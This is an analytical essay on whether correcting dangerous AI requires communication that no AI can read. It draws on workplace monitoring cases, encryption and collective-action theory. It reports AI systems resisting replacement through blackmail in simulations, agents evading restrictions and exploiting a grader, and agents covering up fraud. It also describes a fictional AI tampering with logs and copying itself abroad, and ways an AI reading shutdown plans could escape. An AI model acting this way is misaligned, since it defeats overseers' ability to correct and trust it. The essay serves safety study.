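# Private human communication as a safeguard when AI can monitor messages

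## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

AI systems can now read, search and summarise more written messages than any human staff could, and some employers already use them on their employees' chat and email. This raises a question for people who work on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm: do those who want to stop a dangerous AI system, or a person using one dangerously, need a way of talking that no AI reads? They have to find each other, agree on what is happening and act on it.

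A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misuse is when people use an AI system to harm others or seize power, even if the system works exactly as designed. Correction means remedying either problem by stopping, retraining, restricting or replacing the system, or by removing the people who misuse it. A watcher is whoever monitors communication.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that the record of a model's safety tests has changed overnight. The model may have altered it on its own, or an executive may have had the model alter it to get a dangerous product past a regulator. She cannot tell which. The obvious next step is to ask someone on another team, but AI reads every channel she has at work, including chat, email, shared documents and coding tools, so whoever changed the record may learn of her question before her colleague answers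 it.

The engineer is invented, but similar monitoring has been reported at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account that one unnamed person gave to The Information. According to that account, OpenAI's security team has a version of ChatGPT for tracing leaks, with access to internal documents and to employees' email and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. When the team enters a news article about the company's internal affairs, the system lists the files and channels that contain the published facts, along with the people who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

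### Three watchers

The engineer's situation depends largely on who is watching. A government has the widest powers. With a court order or similar authority, it can make a messaging service hand over the data it holds, tap a network or seize a phone, and it can arrest people. The powers to read communications, and the technical means behind them, are usually called lawful access. Police use lawful access against serious crime, including the sexual abuse of children, and anyone arguing for private communication has to account for what investigators would lose. A government may also correct an AI system itself, for instance when a regulator orders the system off the market. But when officials themselves are misusing AI, the police can monitor or arrest the people best placed to object.

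A company's leaders have less force than a government but can often see more of their employees' messages. The company owns the laptops, the chat service and the mail server, and it can usually read what passes through them without a judge's approval. Molè, who wrote the 2026 book *Monitored at Work*, told Scientific American that privacy law is strong in the European Union, while workers in the United States have far fewer safeguards. Leaders can reassign, dismiss or sue an employee, but they cannot search her home. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, counts AI companies among the possible sources of AI-enabled tyranny in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He adds that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to establish a tyranny would be illegal or at least highly suspicious.

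Leaders also have legitimate reasons to monitor their staff. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes former employees who were not surprised. A company whose models and designs are worth stealing would be negligent if it never checked whether its own staff were stealing them.

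It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is catching thieves or silencing critics. That same month, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had given him a different reason, the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had itself brought in METR after a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not its own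 behaviour. The three write as supporters of whistleblowers. When they wrote, OpenAI had published no further evidence for its account.

A misaligned AI with access to messages is the most unusual of the watchers, and the one we have the least evidence about. It sees whatever its operators have connected it to, which for a work assistant can mean mail, files, calendars and code. It cannot sack or arrest anybody, but if it were capable enough and so inclined, it might behave well during testing, leave an awkward message out of a summary, delete a file, or pass a misleading report to someone who can sack people. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that several models, working as assistants in simulated workplaces, sometimes reported their users to others without being instructed to, though the experiment did not concern an AI trying to escape its own correction.

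These watchers can overlap. A security team that relies on a model to read the company's mail sees what the model shows it. If the engineer suspects that model, she cannot safely report it through the monitored channels, even if everyone on the team is on her side.

### Noticing, agreeing and acting

Correction has three stages, and communication enters each of them differently.

One person can sometimes spot a problem alone by reading a log. More often, the evidence is split between teams, with one holding the test results and another the access records, and somebody has to compare notes. Yet people do raise concerns through ordinary work channels. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Five people familiar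 with the matter told reporters cited by AsiaOne that staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If the Business Standard headline is fair, those warnings failed because the recipients ignored them, and a private channel would not have fixed that.

A watcher can do the most damage when people are trying to agree on what to do. The engineer needs to know whether her colleagues see the same problem and what they would do about it. Many people will refuse an order if ten others refuse, but will go along with it if they expect to be alone. Even if all ten privately object, that isn't enough for such people to refuse. Each has to know that the others object, know that the others know it too, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. People have to talk to reach that point, and the first person to ask the question reveals her own doubts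 to the watcher. According to ABC News, the dismissed OpenAI researchers wrote that the company's communications about their case had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Their claim concerns this stage, but it is the fear of three people with a grievance, not a measurement of what their colleagues did afterwards.

Seeking agreement can also correct mistaken suspicions. The engineer may be wrong because a routine software update rewrote the record, and a colleague could tell her so in a minute. If she is afraid to ask, she may drop a sound suspicion or hold on to a mistaken one until she takes it to a newspaper.

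Staff can act quietly or very publicly. They can tell the board, go to a regulator or a journalist, refuse to work, or cut the power to a data centre. A strike or an open letter needs no secrecy once it has begun, but a shutdown might if the system could copy itself elsewhere after learning of the plan. Refusal is a check only while the person giving the orders needs the people who refuse, so talk among employees would not help much against misuse that a few people can carry out alone. Amodei worries that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

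### The path of a message

Suppose the engineer decides to ask after all. She sends a colleague the message "Did your copy of the test record change too?" A watcher can access the message in four places: her device, the network, the service that carries it, and the colleague's device.

The first place a message can be monitored is the phone or laptop on which the sender types it. A device at either end of a conversation is called an endpoint, and the message exists there in plain text because the sender has to be able to read it. Software that records the screen or the keyboard gets all of it. Meta has put a tool on staff computers that collects data for training AI agents and is allowed to observe employees in Gmail. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when employees asked about this, the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied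 that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". Meta says that it will not use the data in performance reviews and that it has safeguards for sensitive content. Client-side scanning, which some governments want messaging apps to carry out, also works at the endpoint, checking content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption.

The message then crosses a network made up of the office wifi, an internet provider and other machines in between. Most services encrypt the message on this leg, so the network operator cannot read it. The operator can still see that her device contacted a certain service at 11.40 at night and sent a small amount of data. Traffic analysis means inferring who is talking, or about what, from the size and timing of encrypted data.

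Whether a message can be read at the service depends on the kind of encryption. An ordinary workplace chat or mail system decrypts the message on arrival, keeps a readable copy and encrypts it again before sending it to the recipient. Whoever administers the system can search the copy. AI assistants at work can also leave searchable records. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), prompts to its Copilot assistant and the answers are stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. An employer could read such records and discipline an employee for what she typed, but Illingworth notes that nobody has yet shown this happening.

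End-to-end encryption largely prevents the service from reading messages, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. The two phones arrive at a shared secret without ever sending it. In the classic version, both start from two public numbers, a large prime p and a base g. The sender's phone picks a random secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The recipient's phone does the same with its own secret number b. Each phone then raises the remainder it received to the power of its own secret number and divides by p again. Both end up with the remainder of g^(ab), from which they derive the key that encrypts the message. The service carried the first two remainders, but to get the key it would have to work out a or b, and with large enough numbers no known method does that on ordinary computers in a useful amount of time. Current apps use a faster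 relative of this scheme and keep changing the keys as the conversation goes on. One weak point is the initial exchange, when a dishonest service could give each phone a key of its own making and then read the messages as it relays them. Apps such as Signal therefore let two users compare a code to check that this hasn't happened.

The service generally still needs an address to deliver an encrypted message. Metadata means the facts about a message other than its content, such as who sent it, to whom, when, and how large it was. End-to-end encryption does not by itself hide metadata, which can be enough to reveal what a message is about. If an engineer who has never written to the safety team writes to three of its members on the night a test record changes, a watcher can probably guess the subject without reading the text. Using encryption at all can also attract notice. Krouse's *How Google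 Spies on Its Employees*, an investigation from before the current generation of AI monitoring, reported that taking screenshots while using an encrypted messaging app could bring a Google employee to the attention of corporate security.

The message finally reaches the colleague's phone, where it turns back into plain text and the engineer loses all control of it. The colleague can forward it, an AI assistant on his phone may read it to summarise his notifications, or somebody may ask to look. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers it later dismissed to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. As an employer with the power to dismiss them, OpenAI could ask for the messages at the endpoint without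 having to break the encryption.

If the engineer moved from the company chat to an encrypted app on two personal phones, her employer would no longer control the messaging service or, away from the office wifi, the network. The move would not prevent monitoring on the phones themselves.

### What AI changes

None of these four weak points is new. Slack administrators could get at private messages long before anyone used a language model to read them, according to Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations*. The work required to read messages protected most people most of the time. If 5,000 employees each send 40 messages a day, they send 200,000 in all. Someone who spends ten seconds on each message can read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need about 70 full-time readers, and it would have to trust them. In practice, employers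 and police forces chose a suspect first and then read that person's messages.

Linking separate records was harder still. A remark in a chat on Monday, a file opened on Wednesday and a calendar entry on Friday may together show that three people are preparing a complaint, but only to someone who has seen and remembers all three records. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Fortune (2026) that AI and data science now let employers assemble such scattered data into "dossiers", which they can use to punish workers or to try to predict their actions.

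Once reading messages takes little human labour, a watcher can read everyone's messages to find suspects instead of choosing suspects first. Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, says he uses the AI tool Slackbot to find out what concerns his staff and where operations are going wrong. Those are reasonable things for a chief executive to want to know, but the same tool, with the same access, could be asked who has doubts about a particular model. Amodei makes a similar point about states. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public, and that the volume used to be the obstacle. AI could transcribe and connect the recordings into a picture of the loyalties of many or most citizens. He offers no evidence that any government is doing this, but the example shows how a legal limit can depend, unnoticed, on a practical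 one.

### Three positions

Whether correction needs private communication is a question with three answers. They are best treated as hypotheses, since much of the evidence comes from writing on other subjects, such as workplace privacy, protest or policing.

The first claim is that private communication is necessary. If the watcher can see people beginning to agree and can act before they finish, correction stops at the second stage, however many people noticed the problem. Defenders of the claim would want a protected channel, meaning any technical or institutional arrangement that lets people deliberate unmonitored. A walk in the park without phones might qualify. The claim looks too strong as a universal rule, since staff at OpenAI did put their worries in company email. It is more plausible where the watcher is hostile, sees nearly everything and can retaliate quickly.

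The second position is that private communication helps, but people can manage without it. They can complain openly and accept the risk, rely on legal protection for whistleblowers, or leave the job to outside evaluators who have their own access. Correction would then be slower, and fewer people would take part. This position depends largely on whether those substitutes work in practice. The dismissed researchers' open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups shows that they could still speak, but the letter may not correct anything.

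The third position holds that private communication does more to shelter those who misuse AI than those who would stop them. Encryption protects anyone who uses it. A thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a group planning to turn a model on the public, also has to find partners, agree and act, and monitoring may be how the company or the police catch them. This argument is strongest when the misuse comes from junior staff or outsiders. An executive who controls the company's channels has less need for a hidden one, and monitoring that reports to him will not catch him. The choice between the third position and the other two therefore depends largely on how often misuse comes from the top and how often it comes from people whom an honest watcher could stop.

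## Why correcting AI might depend on private communication, and why it might not

The argument that private communication is necessary rests on a series of premises, which differ depending on who is monitoring the messages. A president or chief executive who misuses AI usually needs other people's help, so the argument starts with those people's power to refuse. A misaligned AI may not need anyone's help, so the argument starts instead with the time people take to prepare a shutdown.

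### Misuse by people at the top

Against a leader who is using AI to seize power, the argument runs like this:

1. The leader needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist.
2. Most of them will refuse only if they expect others to refuse too.
3. They come to expect that by talking to one another.
4. AI lets the leader follow those conversations and break up a refusal before it forms.
5. They therefore need some way of talking that the leader's AI cannot read.

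Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar defend the first premise in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

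Davidson discussed the second and third premises in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when the armed forces come to expect it to. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they think is winning. One tactic is to call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. An officer who privately objects hears no one else object and concludes that he is alone. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way against a majority that prefers the old government, because the majority can't safely meet and ask each other what they think. Threshold models of collective action express this reasoning mathematically. The officers fear the new rulers and each other rather than an AI listening in, but they face the same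 problem as the engineer deciding whether to message a colleague.

The fourth premise is a forecast. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI systems loyal to a head of state to make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier. Someone with strong hacking tools might also break into military channels and make it seem that a coup had already succeeded. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), an Oxford paper, makes a similar case about surveillance and criticizes mainstream machine-learning research for paying little attention to technical safeguards that could help the public resist.

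AI may also undermine the argument's first premise. The coups report describes three ways this could happen, all involving AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and strategy.

The most direct risk is singular loyalty, when a leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey him alone. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Strikes stop putting pressure on the leader because AI can do the strikers' jobs, and he can eventually replace even the allies who helped him.

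An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could tell an AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, until compromised systems reached the military. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the strongest AI. They might use it to outmanoeuvre the courts or design weapons that nobody else can match.

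Once a leader has enough obedient robots, it makes no difference whether the soldiers they replaced can talk in private. Davidson thinks it could be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal, if the rest did nothing in a crisis. The leader depends on people earlier, while someone still has to write and review the training code, buy the robots and sign the contracts. If private communication protects against this kind of coup at all, engineers and procurement officers need it most, in the years before the automation is complete.

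### Losing influence without a plot

Some researchers worry that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. As AI takes over those contributions, institutions have less reason to look after the public, and each loss makes the next harder to resist. For example, a company that profits from replacing its workers can spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that would protect them.

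Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop this, and answer "Not necessarily." Part of their reasoning supports the fourth premise above. They think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government. But most of their case doesn't depend on eavesdropping. A firm that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't, even if everyone involved can discuss the problem in complete privacy.

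*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If social upheaval interrupted that progress, people would have more chances to change course, many of them public. On either view, private communication is a minor remedy, because it could help people organise a strike but would not affect the competition that drives the process.

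### A misaligned AI that reads the plan

The second version of the argument needs no ambitious leader:

1. An AI system may try to prevent its own correction.
2. People need time and messages to prepare the correction.
3. The AI can read those messages.
4. Early warning lets it do things that it could no longer do once the shutdown had begun.
5. People therefore have to prepare where the AI cannot read.

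The best-known evidence for the first premise is a simulation in which the third premise also held. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, released in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where they had access to internal email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the manager responsible was having an affair, which gave it a means to obstruct the plan. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 80%, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*.

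The experimenters had given the models a motive for blackmail and the means to commit it, and The Next Web (2026) rightly warns against treating 96% as a rate for real offices. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has largely trained the behaviour away, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail in the test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

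Early warning matters because a shutdown can take much longer to prepare than to carry out. Suppose a company needs five days to find every running copy of a model, revoke its passwords, move customers to another system and check that nothing vital will break. A model that reads about the plan on the first day, rather than learning of it only at shutdown, could use those five days to copy itself to outside computers, warn its other copies, or cast doubt on whoever raised the alarm.

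AI agents have already passed messages in ways their developers did not intend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the internet but not write on it. They got around the restriction and left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mostly to help each other with their task.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how the five premises could fit together. Researchers at an AI company circulate an internal memo warning that its model, Agent-4, is deceptive. Agent-4, which helps run the company's cybersecurity, responds by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. A rival company's AI later audits Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already tampered with its own logs, and the human experts find the results ambiguous. The US president orders Agent-4 shut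 down, but by then a copy is in China. The story is not evidence that an AI would behave this way.

### An AI that finds out anyway

In that story, Agent-4 makes contingency plans before anyone circulates the memo, because it predicts that its developers may catch it. A protected channel would not have stopped it from preparing. It would also be of little use if the AI could break into the phones at either end, or notice that six safety researchers had cancelled their meetings on the same afternoon. RAND, a research organisation, has run crisis exercises in which players could not trust their communication channels.

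An AI agent that already has permission to read messages on a phone would not need to break in. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) summarises a discussion in which Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, set out her concerns about AI agents.

Even so, suspecting a shutdown is less useful to an AI than knowing the date. Agent-4 treats escaping by copying itself elsewhere as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no powerful allies, and no innocent explanation if caught. An AI that acts on a guess may give people the proof they lacked. A protected channel is probably most useful against a system that can understand all of a company's mail but cannot take over every phone nearby, and it may give people very little extra time against a far more capable one.

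### Correction in the open

Courts, regulators and company boards can correct an AI system in public, and sometimes openness works better than secrecy. People can agree on an off switch long before a crisis. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) recalls a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that will not run without a valid authorisation. People don't need to keep a procedure secret if the AI cannot prevent it, even if the AI knows about it. In the mathematical model of relations between people and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), commitments are most likely to work if the parties make them while people still have leverage, which is a reason to start early.

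Openness could also help competing companies stop. Import AI (2026) summarised a model of an AI race in which firms that can monitor each other precisely enough always stop eventually, although each would prefer to stop second.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the AI cannot prevent the procedure. The chip proposal needs countries to coordinate, and Axios concludes that an off switch AI can't defeat will be hard to build. Institutions also rely on insiders for evidence. In the Agent-4 story, the government demands tests of the model only after a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Courts and companies also do some of their work in private. Judges confer behind closed doors, and a board that is thinking of dismissing its chief executive keeps its emails about the decision from him. If an AI summarises those emails for him, the board has the same problem as the engineer.

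### Plotters need secrecy too

Secrecy helps people planning a coup at least as much as people trying to stop one. Forethought's main proposed defence is openness. It wants AI companies to disclose what their models can do, log how staff use them, and review the logs for signs of a plot. Raising a private army in secret has been almost impossible because it takes many people a long time, and Forethought fears that AI will remove that obstacle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a broader case for surveillance, arguing that small groups may one day be able to destroy civilisation.

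Davidson sees a reason to keep an AI company's training and testing teams apart. Anyone planting a secret loyalty in a model would want to know how the testing team looks for one, so that they could train the model to pass. Separating the teams makes that harder, he told AXRP, but it would also make it harder for the engineer to ask whether a colleague's copy of the test record had changed.

Companies could avoid much of this conflict by logging every request to their strongest models and leaving staff conversations unmonitored. Somebody plotting an AI-enabled coup has to instruct models, alter training code or use a great deal of computing power, and logs can record all three. People resisting the coup mostly need to work with other people. Reading staff conversations would also catch fewer plotters as AI replaced their accomplices, since an executive who needs no human help would not have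 to message anyone about the plot.

That answer does not cover thieves, terrorists or army officers planning a traditional coup, because they still have to talk to each other.

### AI systems that watch for the public

Leaders could use AI to watch dissidents, but perhaps AI could also watch leaders on behalf of everyone else. Forethought suggests that AI systems from different companies could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, and that models should alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. People would then have less need to organise in secret.

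A Google DeepMind experiment described by Clark gives some idea of how this might go. Researchers set 100 AI agents to work on 71 maths problems and told them not to cheat. The agents had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used it to "solve" the other 34. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by warning their peers, filing bug reports or refusing to go on. One raised the alarm in private messages and another on the public board. Neither stopped the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel in real time and the agents could not remove false proofs. Most of the others (62%) never noticed the flaw.

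AI monitors may also share the fault they are looking for. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a simple version of this problem. An aligned AI gives up a share x of its resources to benefit people, while a misaligned one keeps everything. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if their expected loss, σq, is smaller than x.

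If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, and a share z of that population is misaligned, the detection rate falls to q = q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the rate when all the monitors are sound. By the first condition, misaligned systems then spread once z passes 1 − x/(σq₀). For illustration, if x = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.8, this tipping point is 75%. If q₀ is only 0.4, it falls to 50%. Below the tipping point the misaligned systems die out, so AI monitors can work well while enough of them are sound. But if every model had inherited a secret loyalty from the same ancestor, the misaligned share would start above the tipping point.

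Some evidence suggests that current models don't reliably guard against wrongdoing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found AI agents covering up fraud and violent crime, and Lynch and colleagues list coaching whistleblowers as one of the four failures they describe. Even a trustworthy AI may be unable to intervene. Davidson points out that if a government controls the hardware of its military robots, nobody else can install different software on them.

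### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

Private communication is not enough by itself to bring about correction. Davidson expects a head of state to seize power openly, claiming legal authority at each step. The leader's opponents could talk freely and still lose, particularly if he already had the robots.

Private communication is not always necessary for correcting AI, because a company can follow a shutdown procedure it agreed on years before. The case for needing it is stronger when a hostile watcher sees nearly everything and retaliates quickly, but only if no outside body has both the evidence and the power to intervene. Those conditions are demanding, and the argument alone does not establish how often they occur together.

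None of the four objections refutes the claim that private communication helps, though it sometimes helps the wrong people. It helps most when the watcher's abilities are limited and the people talking still have some power over the system.

None of these authors defends the full claim that people need communication no AI reads, and the 2026 papers each address a single premise of it. On misuse, Forethought comes closest. It wants secure reporting channels for whistleblowers, but only as a backup in case other kinds of transparency fail. Another Forethought piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, proposes secure private channels as part of an AI tool that would process many people's views and help a group reach a decision. Such a channel might keep an employee's doubts from her boss, but an AI would still read them.

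## What models of collective action predict when a watcher is present

Since the 1970s, sociologists and economists have built mathematical models of people who will act only if enough others do, mostly to explain riots, revolutions and runs on currencies. The classic models don't include AI, and some don't include a watcher, but it is fairly easy to add one and see what changes.

### Thresholds and hidden opinions

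*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point the person starts to gain more than they lose by joining, so people with a lot to lose have high thresholds. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than teachers with it.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody follows. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

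Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, F(r) will have joined at the next step, and the crowd settles where F(r) = r. A small difference in the spread of thresholds can greatly change how many people join. When thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, a standard deviation just below 12.2 gives about six rioters, and one just above it gives nearly 100.

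Granovetter's simple model doesn't include removing people, but a watcher who knew everyone's threshold in his crowd could prevent the riot by detaining only the person with threshold 1. If he detained the person with threshold 50 instead, 50 people would still riot. He therefore gains most from learning early who would follow whom. People rarely reveal their thresholds in public, but they mention them to friends ("I'd sign if Priya did"), and an AI that reads everyone's messages could collect such remarks.

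But the evenly spaced crowd is unusually fragile. Granovetter calculated that, even without a watcher, about half of 100-person crowds drawn at random from a city with the same mix of thresholds would produce at most one rioter. A group with several people at each low threshold would still riot if it lost one of them.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added that people hide what they think. He defined a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. What the person says in public also depends on the rewards and punishments for saying it, which shift as one side gains supporters. Lying about one's views, which Kuran called preference falsification, is uncomfortable, but people put up with it while the opposition looks weak.

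In one of Kuran's examples, everybody publicly supports the government. If people expected more than 20% of the public (counting influential people more heavily) to side with the opposition, each defection would encourage others until the government had no supporters left. The opposition would shrink back to nothing if they expected less than 20%. From outside, a country close to such a collapse looks the same as a contented one. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran later applied the theory to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which also surprised the people leading them.

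Kuran argues that people don't poll one another because a poll takes time and money while most of the benefit goes to others. They therefore know only their own views and perhaps those of relatives and close friends. In his model, the ruler doesn't know what citizens think either. An AI that read private messages could inform the ruler while leaving citizens ignorant of one another's views, and the ruler could then remove the people most likely to expose the discontent.

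That advantage might not last. Once people know that an AI reads their messages, they have reason to falsify their preferences in them too, and the ruler may mistake their caution for loyalty. Kuran thinks the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because governments relaxed their repression, which let people discover how many others were unhappy. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* simulated his theory on a computer and produced the same pattern of rare but sweeping collapses. It also examined how much citizens know about the state of the whole system, which Kuran had not explored.

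### Knowing that others know

The people in Granovetter's crowd can all see each other, but engineers deciding whether to stop work have to rely on messages. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that messages can be a very poor substitute for a shared view of events.

Suppose the two players in his game are engineers, and one of them learns that someone has falsified a safety test. If that is true, both would like to refuse to work, but each would lose more by refusing alone than they would gain by refusing together. Her computer automatically emails the other engineer's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

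If he receives nothing, there was most likely nothing to report, so he keeps working. If she sends the first message and gets no confirmation, either her message or his reply got lost. Her message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.25%, because his reply could only get lost if her message had arrived. She concludes that he has probably heard nothing and will keep working, so she keeps working too. If he receives her message but gets no answer to his reply, he reasons the same way and also keeps working. The same argument applies at every later step, so neither of them refuses even after 50 confirmations.

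People can arrange things by email because hardly anyone reasons through 50 steps. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) says they rely on shortcuts, such as gathering the group and having everyone declare their willingness face to face. But Rubinstein's game is still relevant when a watcher can delay or delete messages, since the engineers could no longer tell a colleague's refusal from a missing reply. *Faulty Communication* found that the problem can persist among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) found that two players coordinate successfully if a mediator informs both of them in the same way and messages rarely fail.

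Chwe (1998), in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, used common knowledge to explain why people hold mass ceremonies and why it helps a group to sit in a circle facing inwards. In both settings, everyone sees the message and sees the others seeing it. One field experiment fits this explanation well. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, Arias found that a radio soap opera changed listeners' attitudes to violence against women when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but had no significant effect on people who heard it alone at home.

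The shape of a network matters for the same reason. In a 1996 working paper, Chwe studied people who tell each other their thresholds through a social network. He found that cliques, groups in which everyone talks to everyone else, create enough common knowledge for collective action.

Ann, Bea, Carl and Dan are each willing to act, but only if at least two others do. They sit around a square table, and each talks only to the neighbours on either side. Ann knows that Bea and Dan are willing, which would make three, but she knows nothing about Carl, who sits opposite. If Carl were unwilling, Bea would need both Ann and Dan, and she doesn't know whether Dan is willing. Bea wouldn't act in that case, so Ann can't count on her and doesn't act either. The others reason in the same way, and nobody acts although all four are willing. If Ann and Carl could also talk, then Ann, Bea and Carl would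 form a clique and could act together.

A watcher who blocked group chats but left one-to-one messages alone could let people learn a lot about each other's views and still prevent them from acting. Chwe also found that the older bandwagon models make collective action look more fragile than it is, so a watcher may need to remove more people than in Granovetter's crowd example.

### How strong the opponent looks

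People also have to guess how hard their opponent will be to beat. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed the standard model of this, at first for speculators attacking a currency. In a simple version, a regime falls if the share of citizens who protest exceeds the regime's strength, θ. Each protester loses c either way and gains 1 if the regime falls.

If everyone knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, everyone protesting and nobody protesting would both be stable outcomes. Morris and Shin showed that only one outcome survives if each citizen has a slightly different private impression of θ. A citizen who is just undecided doesn't know whether most people are more or less optimistic than she is, so she treats every turnout from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She therefore puts the chance of a turnout above θ at 1 − θ, and protesting is worthwhile if that is more than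 c. The regime falls if θ is below 1 − c.

A watcher can raise c by identifying more protesters, even if the punishment stays the same. If c is 0.3, the public can topple any regime that would fall to a protest by less than 70% of citizens. If better surveillance doubles c to 0.6, they can topple only regimes that would fall to less than 40%. Many regimes between those two thresholds would survive, even though no citizen's opinion of them had changed.

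In Edmond's (2013) *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, a regime uses propaganda to look stronger than it is. If the number of signals citizens receive is fixed, making each one precise enough makes the regime harder to overthrow. Unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information, more signals make the regime easier to overthrow, because it has to manipulate them all. AI might create those economies, since a model that can slant one news feed can probably slant a thousand with little extra effort. Edmond's regime misleads citizens but does not spy on them, so his result applies to a watcher who can also alter what people read.

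### Ten engineers and a sealed poll

Suppose ten engineers at an AI company all think a model is too dangerous to keep training, but each will refuse to continue only if at least five others refuse. In Granovetter's terms, each has a threshold of 5. Nobody refuses first, so training goes on. If all ten stopped together, each would see nine others refusing and would keep refusing. Both outcomes are stable, though none of the engineers wants the first.

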